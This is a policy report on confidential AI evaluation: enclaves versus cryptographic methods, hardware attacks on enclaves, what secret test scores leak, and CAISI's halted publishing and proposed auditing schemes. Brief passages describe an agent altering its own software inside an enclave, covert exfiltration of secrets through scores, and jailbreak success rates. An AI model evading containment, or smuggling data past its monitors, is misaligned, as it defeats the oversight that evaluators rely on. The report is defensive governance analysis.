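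| Method | Hides the weights | Hides the questions | Proves which model answered | Published speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chip and software are sound | Less than 5% slower on one H100, by NVIDIA's estimate |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Not from the developer | Yes | Just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-weight model |
| Multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | About 5 minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model |
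| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | About 37 seconds for one input to a 110-million-weight model |

The last three speeds come from the research systems zkLLM, PUMA and NEXUS, published between 2023 and 2025. Newer systems may be faster, but they would need to be much faster than these to be practical. At PUMA's speed, a 500-token answer from a fairly small model would take nearly 42 hours. If zkLLM's time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one run of a trillion-weight model would take about 19 hours.

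An evaluator could reduce the time spent on zero-knowledge proofs by requesting them for only a random sample of answers. If a developer had substituted another model for one answer in ten, 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it. At 19 hours each, those checks would take 24 days on one set of equipment, or less if the developer ran them in parallel on several. This method could help settle a dispute over whether a developer tested the model it sells, but it wouldn't hide classified questions.

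Enclaves are therefore the only one of these methods close to practical for large models. But Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably had to become more efficient and easier to operate before developers could rely on them at scale.

### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave can be trusted only while the secrets in its chip stay protected. An attacker who extracted the signing key could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave and collect whatever either side uploaded.

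In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used cheap equipment placed between a processor and its memory. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from recent hardware. It applied to the Intel technology that Google's pilot used, and could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips. In January 2026, other researchers described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that a malicious host could exploit with software alone. AMD issued a fix.

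The 2025 attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD don't promise to protect against such attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank worried about a remote hacker, but less so for two organisations that don't trust each other, because one of them may have physical access. A developer that hosts the enclave could attack it to get the questions, and an agency that hosts it could attack it to get the weights.

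The two sides could use a neutral data centre, seal the machine, and accept attestations only from chips whose location they have checked. Security would then depend partly on guards and seals, as it does in the clean rooms and classified sites that enclaves might otherwise replace. An enclave without these precautions is still much better for ordinary benchmark questions than an API that gives the developer every prompt. The precautions matter more when the enclave holds weights or nuclear secrets, because a single successful attack could do permanent harm.

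### When testers can't read the answers

The strictest double-blind test would release only a total score. That works for multiple-choice questions but not for red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find failures. They read an answer, notice something odd and change their next prompt. CAISI's staff could hardly have worked out their attack on ChatGPT Agent from a score alone.

Google's pilot avoided this problem because AVERI's staff could read the answers. But when only the evaluators can read them, the developer can't tell whether someone is misusing the model. Bucknall and colleagues say a developer may need assurance that this isn't happening. Agency staff outside the testing team could check for misuse, if the developer trusts them.

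The developer also can't repair a fault that it can't see. The agency could describe the fault with made-up examples, as Anthropic and the NNSA did for the classifier, but a fault that depends on one exact wording would be hard to disguise.

Approving code can also slow testers down. If each new program took 28 minutes to approve, as in the 2024 pilot, a team that wrote 40 programs would spend nearly 19 hours on approvals. But a simple program that passes any prompt to the model needs approval only once. Testers could also probe the model's internal states inside the enclave, though neither pilot tried this.

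Agents are harder to test this way because they need tools and a network of targets. Putting these inside the enclave would add a lot of software for both sides to inspect, while connecting the enclave to outside tools and targets could leak secrets. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave might help contain a dangerous agent, since a model that altered its own software would no longer match its attested hash and the machine would stop. However, the measurements they describe happen as the software loads, so catching later changes would require more checks.

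### What a result gives away

Even an overall score reveals something about a secret test. If a developer learns its model's score on 100 secret questions and then on 99 of them, it can work out from the difference whether the model got the missing question right. A breakdown by subject could also show a foreign government which weapons or networks the evaluators worry about.

Evaluators could misuse scores too. Their marking code runs in the same enclave as the model, so a dishonest evaluator might hide part of the developer's secrets in the scores. A four-digit score can carry about 13 bits, so a thousand scores would carry less than two kilobytes. That is a tiny fraction of a trillion bytes of weights, but it could be enough for a short system prompt.

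A developer that can take the same secret test repeatedly can benefit more easily, by publishing only its best result. Trask and colleagues cite research by Singh and colleagues reporting that one developer tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best. If 27 equally good versions each got 50 of 100 hard questions right on average, and their results varied independently, the best score would typically be about 60 by chance alone.

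An agency can prevent most of this by limiting the number of attempts, rounding the scores or adding a little random noise to them. It could also tell the developer only whether the model passed, but then a developer whose model failed wouldn't know what to fix.

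## Who checks the evaluation if its results are secret?

Hardly anyone outside the US government and the developers can check how CAISI evaluates American models. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and the administration has said little publicly about why. Several proposals would bring in outside assessors, but most would let a developer end the assessors' access or let officials keep the findings secret.

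### How CAISI stopped publishing

Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to hold back its reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. The sources also said the White House had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

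The order gave security agencies the main roles, so a pause while they settled the rules made some sense. But they finished the framework by early August, and in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research. Some officials suspected from the start that another motive was to give Cairncross and his allies more control over evaluations. They also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

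The halt was partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open model, is dated 8 July but cites a market value from 17 July. It names the American models used for comparison. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later that month, does not name the American models it compares with Kimi K3. In a 32-step network attack that UK AISI had earlier used to test Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. Without the models' names, readers can't compare the second figure with any developer's claims.

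### Congress asks why

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican, raised the first questions on 30 June, when he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's role in testing, but argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Senator Ted Budd's office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

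Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August. Khanna (2026) asked for the specific reasons for blocking the reports, removing two directors and deleting information about the testing agreements. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study this propaganda and publish its findings "as appropriate". It did so in 2025, finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

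Khanna wanted answers by 1 September but probably had little chance of getting them. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covers the whole department, not just CAISI.

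Both belonged to the minority party, so neither could issue a subpoena alone. The Democrats won new majorities in November, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate AI companies. Democratic committee chairs could also demand CAISI's unpublished reports.

### Who CAISI answers to, and on what budget

CAISI formally answers to NIST, but two former officials told the Associated Press that it reported informally to a White House office. They asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The story doesn't identify the office, and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about CAISI.

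An informal reporting line is hard to oversee because it may leave no written instructions for a court or committee to request. If testers sent a draft to the White House and toned it down after a phone call, only the people involved would know. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but CAISI can't easily show that it hasn't while its reports stay secret.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. A federal loan brings CAISI's total this year to about $15 million, according to Transformer, or about a sixth of UK AISI's budget. These ratios imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year. It also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

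Secrecy makes it difficult to judge what CAISI achieves with its money. According to Transformer, the safety documents published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, or it may have reported its findings privately. This matters to legislators deciding how much to spend. A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, while another bill would authorise no more than $20 million.

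### The case for secrecy

Disclosing an unfixed weakness or the details of a filter could help attackers and rivals. Because testing is voluntary, a developer that expects embarrassing headlines may also share less with evaluators.

A subtler argument is that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. In 2026, the Pentagon office that tests new weapons took its public reports off its website. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine such material into detailed profiles of American weaknesses (Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026)). Someone could similarly combine a few dozen model evaluations to find the kinds of attack that every developer struggles to stop.

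The Pentagon case also shows why people distrust this argument. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. The year before, the defense secretary had ordered cuts that removed about 74% of the office's staff. Critics think the department wants less scrutiny of its spending. The security concern may be sincere, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the reports.

Secrecy also protects much less when attackers can find a weakness themselves. CAISI disclosed that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop attacks. The disclosure gave criminals little help, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its refusals.

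### The case for disclosure

Evaluators make mistakes, and outsiders can catch them only if they know how the test worked. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agents, told the Associated Press that older tests check only whether an agent booked the right flight. Such tests would miss a serious mistake made along the way. If an agency kept its method secret, nobody outside could point out this flaw.

Small choices in how a test is run can also change a score. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai to test GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also warned that its scores on one software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in set-up. Without these details, readers could mistake the effect of such choices for a difference between models.

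Disclosure also lets readers separate findings from politics. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* supports much of his claim. With a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But the headline claim that DeepSeek costs more than comparable American models was based on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average. A careful reader could see this because the agency published the basis for its claim.

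Political pressure can also keep a whole study from being published. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in a NIST exercise and found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter said it wanted to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays WIRED's reporting. A former staff member said that publishing similar work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. These accounts are anonymous, but they suggest that the problem predates the current administration and that officials may withhold a report before anyone orders them to.

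Secrecy also hides whether the agency treats companies equally. A developer that gets a harsh private report can't find out whether a rival with the same fault got a milder one.

Developers have another reason to want some disclosure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs meet comparable standards. It paused training its most capable models in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It also published a measure of its own progress that it considers commercially sensitive, hoping to establish a shared measure.

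### What evaluators can publish safely

Most of what a reader needs to judge an evaluation would be of little use to an attacker. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests without printing them, and explains that testers tried 30 public techniques for getting around the safeguards. It records that the American models had their outer filters off for the capability tests but kept their trained refusals. It also reports that Z.ai claimed its model's coding ability fell between two recent Claude models, while CAISI measured it as significantly below an older Claude model.

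The same approach could work for an American model. The entries in the middle column are invented.

| Subject | What the agency could publish | What it should hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cyber and biology tests on the version planned for release | Classified thresholds and targets |
| Access received | Filters off, trained refusals on, no reasoning traces | Login details and filter settings |
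| Time | 12 working days and 900 runs | Usually nothing |
| Methods in outline | 40 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each | The exercises themselves and private attack techniques |
| Conclusions | The model can take over small, weakly defended networks | Working attacks and unrepaired weaknesses |
| Disagreements | The developer thinks the exercises were unrealistic | Confidential evidence behind the objection |

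An evaluator could publish the weaknesses it finds after giving the developer a set time to repair them. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days before they publish a flaw. If a repair takes longer, the evaluator could describe only the general type of weakness.

Even accurate reports can mislead if officials choose which ones to release. For example, an agency could test 20 models and publish only the five most flattering results. A public register would expose this by listing every evaluation when it begins, under a code name if the model is still secret. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, generally refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers hadn't registered in advance.

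The agency could also publish a cryptographic hash of each full report on the day the testers finish it. If an official later softened the report, a congressional committee that received the altered version could tell, because its hash would not match the published one.

Congress can see more than the public. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of how it restricts access to advanced models, "with a classified annex if necessary" (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). Evaluation reports could use the same format, so that the public could see the conclusions and cleared legislators could check the evidence.

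### Federally funded research centres

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a check on the NSA. Liu argues that no qualified outsider can catch errors when the NSA's director both oversees the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it.

Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres work almost entirely for the government. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that the extra step would take time and money.

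The plan would protect assessors from commercial pressure better than from political pressure. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts might hesitate to contradict the Pentagon about Anthropic, which the department has fought in court. A second opinion that stays classified would reassure officials but not the public. But Liu's plan calls for published criteria for trusted partners, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

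### Private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would rely on private auditors who examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

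The published report would state the level, scope and reasoning, with secrets removed. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. A developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. This would be a big change, because developers can now substantially affect the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

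An auditor paid by the developer it audits has a reason to keep that developer happy. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that Congress created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. Several of them work for organisations that audit or test AI models, so they have a professional interest in the scheme, although such organisations also have much of the expertise.

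To address the payment problem, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a separate body to accredit and fund independent evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An evaluator working there could notice trouble as it happens, whereas almost all the recent cases of misbehaving agents were discovered only afterwards (Sanger, 2026).

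Sanger also writes that the White House accord commits its signatories to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. But the four steps that NDTV Profit listed include an external auditor and no embedded experts, so the commitment may be looser than he suggests. The signatories later set deadlines for carrying out the accord, and those that Reuters reported cover auditors and board committees but not embedded evaluators.

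The idea comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites under agreements with governments. By contrast, an AI company that invites evaluators can ask them to leave, and the Associated Press noted in November that developers can limit outside evaluators' access and drop their evaluations.

A whistleblower also needs someone to tell. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. But a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. Evaluators' contracts should therefore name an official they may warn about a serious danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

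### State law

A state can compel some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, explain what type of information they removed and why.

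As passed, the act doesn't require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. It does require large developers to summarize the risks from using their models internally and send the summaries to the state, which can keep them from the public.

| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who can end the access | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research centres | The federal government | The developer, while testing is voluntary | Cleared agencies, and the public if they choose to publish |
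| Audits under Brundage and colleagues' scheme | Often the developer, until other ways to pay exist | The developer, unless a law or contract prevents it | The board and executives, sometimes regulators, and the public in edited form |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | The developer | The developer, and anyone the evaluators may warn |
| California's 2025 act | The developer, if it hires one | The developer | The public in edited summaries, with some reports for the state alone |

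Congress could replace state rules like California's. The draft bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year would also stop states from regulating how developers build frontier models. In return, according to Transformer, each frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.
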